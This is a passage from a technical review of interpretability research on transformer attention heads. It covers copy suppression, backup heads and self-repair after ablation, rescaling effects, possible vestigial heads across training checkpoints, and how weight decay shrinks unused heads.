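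Dahiya and Blondin traced part of the failure to a group of heads that copied the repeated name. Replacing those heads' outputs with averages improved the model's preference for the right name. When the researchers changed only the name that these heads read at its first mention, the heads promoted the new name instead, which is good evidence that they were copying the name they read.

They then found the head that most supported the right answer at the end of training and examined it during the dip, when it had barely begun to suppress the repeated name.

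| Model | Attention to the repeated name's second mention: dip → end | Direct effect on the repeated name's logit: dip → end | Improvement recovered by transplanting the final head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.9% → 93.4% | −0.034 → −6.22 | 35.3% |
| Pythia 410M | 6.2% → 33.6% | −0.005 → −2.10 | 67.9% |
| Pythia 1B | 1.4% → 52.7% | −0.025 → −7.27 | 40.5% |

For the last column, Dahiya and Blondin gave the head in the early model its final weights and left everything else unchanged. In Pythia 160M, this moved the right name from an average of 0.753 logits behind the wrong one to 0.849 ahead. The early model therefore already contained most of what the suppressing head needed to work, but the head had not yet learned to suppress.

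Copying came before suppression, as the naive-copying theory predicts, but the order doesn't prove that copying caused the suppressing head to form. Dahiya and Blondin note that the training data could also explain the order. One could test this by delaying copying during training and checking whether suppression also appears later. Dahiya and Blondin also chose the heads for their effect on one task, and did not measure how much of the heads' activity on ordinary text is copy suppression.

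Their results fit the overconfidence theory less well. When suppression began to develop, during the dip in Pythia 160M, the model gave the repeated name, which was the wrong answer, an average probability of only 2.4 per cent, and the right name 1.2 per cent. However, the head may have been helping more on other texts, where the model was more confident.

The sorting model suggests a fourth possibility, that a suppressing head starts out as a redundant one. Both heads in that model first copied numbers, and one gradually did less of the copying before it switched to suppression. Urdshals and Urdshals think the task was too easy to need two copying heads, so weight decay shrank the weaker one until it was more useful for making small corrections. They did not test this by varying the weight decay, and nobody has shown that L10H7 developed the same way.

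### Is L10H7 functional?

L10H7 is functional in two of the three senses, because it changes GPT-2 small's predictions and its direct effect lowers the average loss on text like the model's training data. This benefit rules out the malfunctioning-backup reading, under which removing the head would lower the loss. L10H7 and L11H10 account for 39 per cent of the self-repair in one experiment on the name-completion task, but L10H7 is also useful in the intact model.

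The evidence does not show that the head is functional in the third sense, which requires that this benefit explain why the head formed or persisted. L10H7 could have begun as a correction for naive copying, or as a byproduct that later became useful. The Pythia checkpoints make the first explanation more plausible, but they are evidence about different heads in different models.

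## Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads involved when GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some of these heads looked like spares. They added little to the prediction of "Mary" until the researchers ablated the heads that normally produce it, and then the spares produced it instead. Later studies found this self-repair in many other models, and on ordinary text. It is odd that training produces spares, because a model's heads don't fail in normal use.

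### How GPT-2 small finds the right name

The task is called indirect object identification, since the missing name is the indirect object of "gave". The model has to find the names in the sentence, discard the one that appears twice and output the other. In GPT-2 small, this takes three main steps:

1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has already appeared. Induction heads help with this.
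2. At "to", other heads pick up that signal and steer later heads away from "John".
3. Three name movers, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit.

Wang and colleagues measured performance as the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name. The difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of sentences. The name movers copy names in general. When the researchers passed a single name through a name mover's OV circuit, that name was among the top five tokens it promoted more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

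### Removing the name movers

Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages from similar sentences about three unrelated people. The lead fell by only 5 per cent. They measured every head's direct effect again and gave the name "backup name movers" to the eight largest contributors that they had not already assigned to another group.

Of the eight backup heads, four behaved much like name movers in the intact model. Two others attended equally to "Mary" and "John" and copied both, one mostly copied "John", and one attended to the second "John". Wang and colleagues chose the cut-off for the group arbitrarily and note that these heads matter less individually than the other heads in the circuit.

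Two of the eight heads, L9H0 and L9H7, cannot be backups in the strict sense. They are in the same layer as two of the name movers and in an earlier layer than the third, so ablating the name movers cannot change their output. They must have been making much the same contribution all along, and they stood out only once ablation removed the larger contributors. The other six are in layers 10 and 11, where they can respond to the loss of the name movers in layer 9.

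In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) later confirmed the takeover on a different set of sentences. Ablating the three name movers changed the lead, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Ablating them together with the eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate ablations. They also used joint ablation to find backup heads without starting from a list of known ones. When they ablated the name movers and held these backup heads at their original outputs so that they could not react, the lead fell sharply.

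### How a name mover holds a backup head back

A backup head reads the residual stream after the name movers in layer 9 have written to it. If they have copied "Mary", the backup head attends less to "Mary". Ablating the name movers removes this effect, so the backup head attends to "Mary" and copies the name itself.

The weights provide some evidence for this account. *Copy Suppression* calculated how a name mover's output would affect the queries of later heads, using the 141 names that are single tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. When a name mover copied a name, backup heads tended to avoid that name, while negative heads tended to attend to it.

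The two kinds of head therefore repair the damage in opposite ways. A backup head starts copying "Mary", while a negative head such as L10H7 suppresses less because it no longer receives the prediction it was suppressing. When the researchers replaced the name movers' input to the two negative heads with outputs from a sentence about other people, both heads attended about equally to the two names.

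*Copy Suppression* calculated its figure of 39 per cent for L10H7 and L11H10 by measuring how much each later head added to the lead before and after the ablation, then dividing each head's change by the total change across all later heads. Since both heads suppress bad copies on ordinary text, a large part of the first known case of self-repair comes from heads that have another function.

L11H10 can also compensate for the loss of L10H7, because it is in a later layer. L10H7 lowers the score of "love" in "All's fair in love and", which leaves L11H10 less to suppress. If L10H7 is missing, the prediction reaches L11H10 at full strength, and L11H10 suppresses it more. The researchers tested this by blocking L10H7's output from later components while still letting it reach the final logits. The loss rose, and about half of the rise disappeared when they let L11H10 receive the output again.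 Without that information, L11H10 had apparently been suppressing tokens that L10H7 had already suppressed.

It is less clear what the backup heads detect. Most of them hardly changed when the researchers edited the signal reaching the later heads' queries to remove the part of a name mover's output that raises the logit of "Mary". They must be responding to something else that the name movers write.

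### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues named self-repair the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. They ablated whole layers in a model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. After each ablation, they measured how the direct effects of all later layers changed.

In the examples studied, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer, while the remaining attention layers hardly changed. Many later MLPs, which lowered the logit of the most likely token in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation. For ablations in the middle of the network, where the effect was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the drop in the answer's logit. At layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from MLPs.

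A later component can make up for a missing earlier one in two ways. It can add something it otherwise wouldn't, as a backup head does, or it can stop subtracting something, in which case it doesn't look like a spare part.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

Factual prompts and sentences about Mary and John are narrow tests, and removing a whole layer is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads, one at a time, in several model families. For Pythia-1B they used a million tokens of The Pile, the dataset that trained it. They defined self-repair as

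self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the right token's logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

On average, many heads in the later layers of these models were partly self-repaired, but few were fully repaired. Repair also varied widely between tokens. For the same head, later components could restore almost nothing on one token and more than was lost on another, so that removing the head improved the prediction. Some heads had large direct effects that were not clearly related to the damage from removing them. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

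They also report, less formally, that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to be self-repaired. Their measure covers only direct effects, so it would miss a later head that restored information other heads use.

### Repair by rescaling

Some self-repair comes from the final rescaling before the logits, called LayerNorm in many models, without any component changing its behaviour. This step divides the residual vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number, which enlarges the other components' contributions.

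If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, and no other component reacts, then

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

The same formula applies to the lead of one token over another. Suppose the correct token leads by 10 and the head supplies 0.5 of that. If S/S′ is 1.02, the lead changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so the 2 per cent change in scale makes up for more than a third of the 0.5 lost.

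Rushing and Nanda measured this ratio for a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head's direct effect was greatest. The ratio exceeded 1 on 91 per cent of these tokens under resample ablation and on all of them under zero ablation. In Pythia models, each layer's heads and MLP run in parallel, so no component comes after the heads in the last layer, and any repair of those heads must come from the rescaling.

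Estimates of how much rescaling matters vary widely. Rushing and Nanda suggest that it makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, but they looked only at the 2 per cent of tokens with the highest direct effect and limited each token's figure to between 0 and 100 per cent. Without those steps, the averages were too extreme to be useful. They treat the figure as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), a later study of true-or-false questions, found that rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the responses checked.

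### Erasing neurons

Rushing and Nanda also traced the MLPs' part in self-repair to individual neurons. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron reacts by subtracting 0.7. The head's direct effect is 1.0, but removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3 and the other 0.7 counts as self-repair.

A few neurons can account for much of this repair. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the last MLP, made up for at least 10 per cent of the head's direct effect in more than 40 per cent of the cases examined. But the neurons that compensate differ from one text to another. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16 per cent of tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly in both directions, and their effects largely cancelled out, so the erasing neurons are only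 part of the MLPs' response.

### Switches and counterweights

Ahmad and colleagues argue that most self-repair comes from parts of the model that already counteract a component while the model is intact. The word "backup" instead suggests a head that stays off until another head fails. An ordinary ablation can't distinguish the two, because it compares the intact model with only one damaged version, so the researchers weakened a component's signal gradually.

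They describe a later component's contribution to the right answer as

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the earlier component's signal. It is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone, and −1 when the signal favours the opposite answer. The slope γ is negative for a counterweight. The invented numbers below show how three kinds of head would respond.

| Later head | Full signal (λ = 1) | Half signal (λ = 0.5) | No signal (λ = 0) |
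|---|---|---|---|
| Negative head (own = 0, γ = −0.4) | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Backup head on a straight line (own = 0.4, γ = −0.4) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Backup head with a switch | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

All three make up for 0.4 when the signal disappears, and only the half-strength test distinguishes the second from the third. The first two differ only in where they start, so a head could look dormant because its own contribution and its reaction to an earlier head happen to cancel.

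Ahmad and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on true-or-false questions. They examined 81 later components, mainly single neurons. Of these, 68 responded measurably to the earlier signal, and 52 of those 68 acted as counterweights. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths predicted the responses at two others fairly well. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

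This is good evidence against a switch for those seven heads, though it leaves three unexplained. Ahmad and colleagues describe self-repair in general as the release of an existing opposition. That goes beyond their evidence, since they studied one task in detail and chose components whose outputs clearly related to truth or falsehood. A straight-line response also doesn't show why training produced it, since training that rewarded protection against failures could have built that protection out of counterweights.

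### Did training select backups as insurance?

The first explanation is that backup heads exist because they protect the model against losing other heads. Wang and colleagues proposed this in their original paper, suspecting that training GPT-2 with dropout had made it able to work without some of its parts.

Self-repair can occur in models trained without dropout. The Chinchilla model in which McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect was trained without it, and so were the Pythia models. Dropout may still have strengthened self-repair in GPT-2. Testing this would require training the same model with and without dropout and comparing the two.

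Without dropout, it is hard to see why training would produce heads that serve only as backups. If a backup head adds nothing on any training text, and small changes to its weights would make no difference either, the loss supplies no gradient to build or maintain it, and weight decay would gradually shrink its weights. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to a useless head on every measurement of single heads in the intact model. Training without dropout is similarly limited because it only runs the intact model.

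McGrath and colleagues conjecture that "natural dropout" could be one reason training favors backup heads. If gradient descent occasionally breaks a component during training, the model would benefit from having a replacement. But breakages would have to be fairly common. Suppose a backup head lowers the loss by 0.20 nats whenever a name mover has failed and raises it by 0.001 nats the rest of the time. The backup head then lowers the average loss only if the name mover fails more than about one time in 200. McGrath and colleagues did not measure how often components break.

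The pattern of repair doesn't look much like insurance either. Insurance would be most valuable for heads that many others depend on, yet previous-token and induction heads seem to get little backup. Some models have several induction heads active at once, which may protect induction through redundancy rather than backup.

### Are backups a by-product of other work?

The second explanation is that self-repair results from components doing jobs that are useful in the intact model. This clearly explains some self-repair. The final rescaling applies to every vector, whether or not anyone has ablated a head, and negative heads lower the loss on ordinary text.

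Backup heads are a harder case, but there is evidence that they also function in the intact model. Rushing and Nanda observed GPT-2 small's backup heads moving names on more general text, with nothing ablated. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backup heads began to move names too.

Rushing and Nanda explain this with a hypothesis called iterative inference, in which each layer updates the residual stream to improve a draft of the answer. Several heads can move names. The first one to detect that a name is needed supplies it, and later heads then do not. Ablating the first head leaves the name missing when the next head reads the stream, so that head supplies it instead. In GPT-2 medium, they found a head that does less when they add its own output to its input, as expected if heads write some signal that a task is complete.

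Ordinary training could teach a later head to supply a missing name and to hold back when the name is already there. Supplying the name lowers the loss whenever the earlier heads have missed it. Holding back can also lower the loss, because copying the name twice could make the model overconfident. A backup head could therefore develop even if no head ever failed during training.

Arora's suggestion that backup heads have other main functions fits this account. Another proposal from online discussions is that they correct earlier heads' errors and omissions. This kind of error correction is hard to distinguish from iterative inference. If either is right, backup heads in an intact model should contribute more on texts where the name movers contribute less, which researchers could check without ablating anything.

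Wang and colleagues give another reason why heads may look redundant on a narrow task. They think that gradient descent is unlikely to favour perfectly redundant parts, but that two parts with different uses across all the training text may well overlap on one kind of sentence.

How self-repair changes with model size also supports the by-product explanation. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated the heads that retrieve the right name in six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They compared the models at the point where ablation had removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution to the lead.

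| | Pythia 410M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Restored because negative heads suppressed less | about 0.37 | about 0.05 |
| Restored in total | about 0.55 | about 0.12 |
| Final change in the lead | about +0.05 | about −0.38 |
| Suppression by negative heads in the intact model | 1.1 | 0.2 |

The smallest model recovered slightly more than it lost, while the largest recovered only about a quarter of its loss. Most of the difference comes from the negative heads. In the smaller models, the correct name's lead rises too high in the middle layers, and later heads reduce it. In the two largest, the lead never overshoots, so there is little suppression to remove. If self-repair were a safeguard against losing heads, one might expect the largest models, which have the most spare heads, to recover the most.

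Gupta and colleagues also examined checkpoints of four of the models. Suppression broadly rose and fell with the overshoot, as expected if the purpose of suppression is to correct the overshoot. They note that this is only a correlation, since they did not change the overshoot and measure the effect on suppression.

### Are some of them malfunctioning?

The third explanation is that the backup head is malfunctioning. It would then interfere even while the name movers are working, so removing it would lower the loss on ordinary text.

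A few observations suggest this. Some backup name movers copy the wrong name even in the intact model. Many of the neurons that Ahmad and colleagues studied work against the right answer until someone weakens the earlier signal. But these effects hurt performance on a single task, and L10H7 does similar harm while lowering the loss overall.

*Copy Suppression* reports that, for ten of the twelve heads in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, ablating the head's direct effect noticeably raised the average loss on ordinary web text. Four of the eight backup name movers are in that layer, so at least two of them do useful work in the intact model. Whether the other six do is an open question.

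Another, more ordinary explanation for the wrong-name copying is that a head that copies both "Mary" and "John" may be useful in the many sentences where either person could come next. Copying both looks faulty only because this task has a single right answer.

### Repair in normal use

A model in use never has a head ablated, but it often receives damaged input, such as misspelled words or badly scanned text. If self-repair helps the model handle such input, training could reward it directly, because ordinary web text contains many errors.

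In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained two small transformers without MLPs only on clean number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, then tested whether they could still predict the next number when some of the numbers were corrupted. The larger model still got half of its predictions right with 40 per cent of the numbers corrupted. After further training on sequences with half of their numbers corrupted, it could tolerate 90 per cent corruption.

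Five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters often still answered questions correctly when words were deleted, replaced or misspelled, or when irrelevant sentences were mixed in. But their accuracy fell steadily as these changes increased.

This shows recovery under conditions that a model meets in practice, but not that backup heads are responsible. Garg and Beck count a case as repaired if the model answers correctly, which it can do simply because enough of the input survives. Half of an arithmetic sequence, for example, is often enough to work out the rest. They describe their subject as related to self-repair after ablation but distinct from it.

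One experiment combined the two kinds of damage by ablating heads and corrupting the input sequences. Ablating half or more of the heads in a single layer, or even all eight, left the number model's accuracy on corrupted sequences close to normal. Recovery therefore doesn't seem to depend on a special set of repair heads in one layer. However, the figures are averages over the layers tested, which could hide one layer that matters a great deal. A more direct test would be to corrupt the sentence about Mary and John and see whether the backup heads contribute more as the name movers contribute less.

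Compression is another kind of damage in real models, and it affects the heads themselves. Developers often store weights at lower precision to save memory. Gupta and colleagues reduced the weights of ten name-retrieving heads in Pythia 410M to 4-bit numbers, using a deliberately crude method. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the correct name's lead fell by only 0.54. Self-repair can therefore protect a model in use, at least a small one. That benefit cannot explain why self-repair developed, because the compression happened after training.

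## Heads left over from earlier in training

Unlike self-repair, which can become useful after training, vestigial heads had a use earlier in training and have since lost it. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, argues that researchers who look only at finished models will mistake some of these heads for functional ones. In her 2023 essay in The Gradient, she calls looking only at finished models "interpretability creationism".

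### Saphra's argument

The essay begins with small birds that raise cuckoo chicks. Europeans once explained this as hospitality towards an honoured guest, which makes little sense to anyone who knows how cuckoos evolved. Saphra thinks interpretability researchers risk telling similar stories. For example, they may find an attention pattern that follows the grammar of a sentence and assume the model uses it.

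Early in training, language models behave much like n-gram models, which predict the next word from the few words before it. They learn more complex linguistic patterns later. Parts of the model that formed in the early stage could survive into the later one without being useful there.

Saphra also doubts that ablating parts of a finished model is enough to show what they do. In a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she imagines a neuron whose removal makes a model bad at French. The neuron may just interact strongly with the rest of the model, so the damage does not show that its function is to produce French.

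The same problem could make a vestigial head look useful. If the head now writes the same vector on every text and later layers rely on that vector, zero ablation could raise the loss, but mean ablation would not. A useful head can also look vestigial under ablation if another head compensates for its removal.

Saphra's remedy is to repeat the analysis at several checkpoints. If a structure is responsible for an ability, she expects the two to arise together. She recalls a language model that developed a certain internal structure just before it improved rapidly on difficult grammar. Timing alone shows correlation, and Saphra accepts that causal claims need interventions. Ablating the same head at several checkpoints gives both kinds of evidence.

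### Class-selective neurons

Saphra's main example in the interview comes from image classifiers. Some of their neurons respond strongly to only one class of image, such as cats, and one might assume that the network needs them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by discouraging selectivity during training. They measured each neuron's selectivity as

SI = (μₘₐₓ − μᵣₑₛₜ) / (μₘₐₓ + μᵣₑₛₜ)

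where μₘₐₓ is the neuron's average response to the class that activates it most, and μᵣₑₛₜ is its average response to all the others. The index is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every class and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one. Leavitt and Morcos added a penalty to the training loss that grew with the network's average index.

In ResNet18, trained on a dataset of small images, a moderate penalty cut average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57 to 53.60 per cent. A stronger penalty cut selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as with no penalty. Still stronger penalties lowered it. In a second network, trained on different images, reducing selectivity did not improve accuracy, but selectivity could be cut by more than half without harm. Saphra's summary, that preventing selectivity improves performance, is therefore right only for ResNet18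 under moderate penalties.

The experiment shows that the networks did not need so much selectivity, but not that selectivity was vestigial, because Leavitt and Morcos did not test whether it had been useful earlier in training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a larger network, ResNet-50. Selectivity in its early and middle layers rose sharply during the first pass through the training data, then fell over the next few passes without disappearing. Ablating the most selective neurons generally did more damage during that early period than later. Strongly penalizing selectivity from the start of training lowered the final accuracy, but starting the same penalty after the first pass made little difference. Ranadive and colleagues call the remaining selective neurons a vestige.

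This is good evidence that selectivity matters early in training and much less later. It is weaker evidence about individual neurons, because the study tracked average selectivity, and the neurons that were selective at the end may not be the ones that were useful at the start. A network can also adapt to a penalty that begins late, so its final accuracy doesn't show what the selective neurons would otherwise have contributed. The study also complicates Saphra's example, because strong suppression from the start did harm, including in ResNet18.

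The image classifier results are also about neurons rather than attention heads. Selectivity describes only which images activate a neuron. A head's QK and OV circuits could change separately, so the head could lose its old attention pattern and still write the same kind of output. The results show that a network can stop depending on something it once needed, but not that this happens to heads.

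### What would prove that a head is vestigial

Showing that a head is a vestige, and not a spare or a head with a new job, would take evidence of three things:

1. Ablating the head at an earlier checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The finished head still has the structure that did the earlier work, such as the same attention pattern and OV circuit.
3. The head contributes nothing now, even when one also removes the components that may have taken over its work.

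If the second condition fails, nothing is left over, because training has overwritten the old structure. The third guards against mistaking a redundant copy or a backup for a vestige. If S is the set of possible substitutes, the benefit of head h in their absence is

B(h, with S removed) = L(S and h removed) − L(S removed)

For example, suppose ablating an old head doesn't change the loss, and ablating its replacement raises the loss by 0.05 nats. If ablating both also raises it by 0.05 nats, the old head meets the third condition. If ablating both raises it by 0.30 nats, the old head lowers the loss by 0.25 nats when its replacement is missing, so it has kept a useful ability.

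The loss in these tests should cover text like the model's training data, not just one task.

### Induction heads that drop out

Michel and colleagues found evidence in 2019 that the relative importance of heads takes shape early in training. If that were true of all heads, few would become vestigial. But recent studies of language model checkpoints show that heads can gain and lose roles much later.

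Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked induction heads through the training of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP weights for each token. Xu tested up to ten checkpoints of each model on sequences of random tokens, and counted a head as an induction head if its attention to the induction target was at least 50 times its attention to other positions.

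Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE all developed induction heads early, but the set of heads kept changing. Xu compared the first set with the final one by dividing the number of heads in both sets by the number in at least one. The result was 0.33 for Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE, where 1 would mean that nothing had changed. OLMo only gained heads, while the other two models also lost strong early ones.

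The ratios of OLMoE's two strongest early heads fell from 165 to 3 (L7H15) and from 156 to 1 (L6H1). Both had become duplicate-token heads, which attend to an earlier copy of the current token. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", such a head attends from the second "cat" to the first "cat", not to "sat".

The finished model still uses L6H1, so the head is not a vestige. Zeroing it lowered accuracy on the random-token test by 3.1 percentage points, a large drop for a model that got only about 4 or 5 per cent right. Zeroing L3H15, which had been a duplicate-token head throughout training, lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. Xu concludes that finding duplicates is a step in induction. The usual pairing of a previous-token head with an induction head does not require that step, so it is unclear how these heads help. The ablations are still good evidence that they do.

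Pythia's three dropouts are better candidates for leftover heads. Zeroing them together lowered accuracy by 10.2 points at the checkpoint where induction heads first appeared, but made no clear difference in the finished model. By then all three had become sink heads, so they had lost at least part of their old attention pattern. However, they may be idle only on the kind of text tested, as the sink head in Llama 2 7B was on Wikipedia articles.

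OLMoE's L10H2 is the closest candidate for a vestige. It also became a sink head, but its attention ratio for the induction target fell only from 59 to 20, so it kept a weakened form of its old pattern. Zeroing it in the finished model lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, about as much as zeroing random heads from the same layer. However, Xu measured its early usefulness only as part of a group, and did not remove it together with the induction heads that formed later.

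Few sink heads can be former induction heads. Xu's count of sink heads in Pythia 1B grew from 7 to 63, and only three heads had left the induction set. The other sink heads could have had different functions earlier in training, or none. Once a head became a sink, it remained one at every later checkpoint Xu examined.

Xu studied one training run of each model, so other runs might produce different dropouts. The finished models also got so few answers right that small changes in accuracy are hard to interpret, although Xu compared each one with several random ablations.

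### Heads that carry grammatical number

A model that reads "The keys to the cabinet" should predict "are" rather than "is", so it has to carry the fact that "keys" is plural to the end of the phrase. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that do this in Pythia 1B and in ten training runs of Pythia 410M. At step 2,000 of 143,000, Pythia 1B already handled 99.0 per cent of the test pairs correctly, compared with 94.8 per cent at the end of training.

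Yao and colleagues gave each head two scores. Necessity is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that disappears when the head is mean-ablated. To measure sufficiency, they replaced the head's output with the one it produces when "keys" in the sentence is changed to "key", then divided the resulting shift towards "is" by the shift that comes from changing the word itself. The table gives the lower of each head's two scores in Pythia 1B.

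| Training step | L15H7 | L15H2 | L13H7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

L13H7 had overtaken both early heads by step 18,000. Many of the same MLP neurons still processed the subject's number, but their signal now travelled mainly through L13H7.

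L15H2 still does part of its old work, so it is not a vestige. L15H7 is harder to classify. It was clearly useful early in training, and the small effect it has at the end still comes almost entirely from attending to the subject. That suggests it does a weaker version of the same job, but Yao and colleagues do not report how its weights changed.

L15H7 could also have become a backup. It is two layers after L13H7, so it can respond to what L13H7 writes, as the later backup heads in GPT-2 small respond to name movers. It can't fully replace L13H7, because ablating L13H7 in the finished model removes about 67 per cent of the preference for the right verb, even though L15H7 can still respond. L15H7 might supply some of the remaining third. Ablating both heads together would test this, but Yao and colleagues do not report doing so.

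Changes like this seem to be common. In six of the ten Pythia 410M runs, the leading head at step 2,000 no longer led at the end of training, and no run kept the same top three. Two of those six runs had sudden rises in loss, so disrupted training may explain some of the changes.

Yao and colleagues hypothesize that the early, more diffuse mechanism serves as a scaffold for the later one. If so, an early head might have been useful partly because it helped the later mechanism form. One could test this by disabling the early heads during training and checking whether L13H7 still comes to perform their function.

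### What remains when in-context learning fades

In these studies the models kept an ability while the heads responsible for it changed. A model that stops using an ability seems more likely to leave idle heads behind. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found small transformers that stopped using one, in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. Each training sequence contained eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by an image for the model to label. The model could copy the label from a matching image in the sequence, which is in-context learning, or memorise it, since a character's label never changed.

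To distinguish the two, the researchers tested the models on sequences with new, arbitrary labels, so the models could not answer from memory. In-context learning appeared and then faded, while the training loss kept falling. The researchers found that regularisation could make the ability last, but they did not test large language models. In experiments reported in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024), in-context learning weakened but survived when half of the examples in each sequence were relevant, and did not fade at all in a different task where every example was relevant.

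Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to the heads in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. They trained a two-layer transformer without MLPs on a shorter version of the task, in which the model sees two labelled images of characters and then labels a third. Early in training, previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second found the matching image and copied its label. The finished model had memorised which label belonged to each character, but it still copied that label from the sequence. When the researchers swapped the two labels in the sequence, the early model gave the label next to the matching image, while the finished model gave the memorised one.

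The second-layer heads hardly changed during this switch. When Singh and colleagues put the final second-layer weights into earlier checkpoints, those checkpoints behaved almost as they had with their own weights, both while the model was learning in context and after it had stopped. The change came from the first layer, where heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to their own position.

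The first layer remained essential. The finished model scored 98.7 per cent on a test of the final strategy, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Accuracy fell to 57.5 per cent when the researchers removed the first layer's contribution to the second layer's keys, and to 59.3 per cent when they removed its contribution to the values. So neither layer as a whole is vestigial. The second kept its structure and is still in use, while the first lost its old attention pattern and now has a different function. These tests treated the first layer as a unit, so one of its eight heads could still be idle.

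The structure shared by in-context learning and the final strategy can develop without in-context learning. The finished model's dependence on two layers is therefore not necessarily a relic of in-context learning, even though a one-layer model can also learn the final strategy. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on data that allowed only the final strategy, second-layer weights taken from partway through training could still support in-context learning when transplanted, but weights from early or late in the run could not.

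### Does any known head qualify?

None of the heads in these studies has been shown to meet all three conditions.

| Heads | Useful earlier? | Old structure persists? | Contributes nothing now, even without substitutes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE L6H1 | Probably; tested in a group | No | No; still contributes |
| OLMoE L10H2 | Probably; tested in a group | Partly | Unknown; idle alone on one task |
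| Pythia 1B's three dropouts | Yes, as a group | Partly at most | Unknown; idle as a group on one task |
| Pythia 1B L15H7 | Yes | Unclear | Unknown; a small contribution remains |
| First layer of the two-layer model | Yes | No | No; still contributes |
| Second layer of the two-layer model | Yes | Yes | No; still contributes |

L10H2 comes closest to being a leftover head, but someone would have to show that it was useful on its own early in training and that it stays idle on ordinary text when the later induction heads are missing. The clearest cases, L6H1 and the heads in the first layer of the two-layer model, changed roles during training.

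This is weak evidence that vestigial heads are rare. The studies tracked a few abilities at a limited number of checkpoints, so they would have missed a head whose early function was not among those abilities. Vestigial heads may also be hard to detect if weight decay erodes their old structure once the gradient stops maintaining it.

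## How weight decay changes which heads appear

If weight decay thoroughly removed the heads that the gradient does not maintain, trained models would contain few vestigial heads and few dormant backups, and the many heads that look idle would need another explanation. How thoroughly it removes them depends on the length of training, the optimiser and the strength of the decay.

### How fast an unused head fades

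Let η be the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and λ the decay rate. A weight that receives no gradient shrinks by a factor of (1 − ηλ) per step, so after t steps the share left is

(1 − ηλ)ᵗ ≈ exp(−ηλt)

With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, weight decay shrinks each weight by 0.003 per cent per step. After 100,000 steps of decay alone, each matrix is about 5 per cent of its original size. The QK and OV circuits are each a product of two matrices, so each circuit is about 0.25 per cent of its original size.

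Research models often train for much less time. Gu and colleagues trained their 60-million-parameter models for 20,000 steps, with a learning rate that fell from 0.0004 along a cosine curve. If the rate fell to zero, it averaged about 0.0002, and an unused head would have kept about 67 per cent of each matrix and 45 per cent of each circuit.

| Training run | Decay rate | Left of each matrix | Left of each circuit |
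|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 steps at 0.0003 | 0.1 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 100,000 steps at 0.0003 | 0.01 | 74% | 55% |
| 20,000 steps, cosine from 0.0004 | 0.1 | 67% | 45% |
| 20,000 steps, cosine from 0.0004 | 0.5 | 14% | 1.8% |

Weight decay can't remove unused heads in short runs at ordinary decay rates or in long runs with weak decay. An unused head may remain in such a model because its weights haven't had time to shrink.

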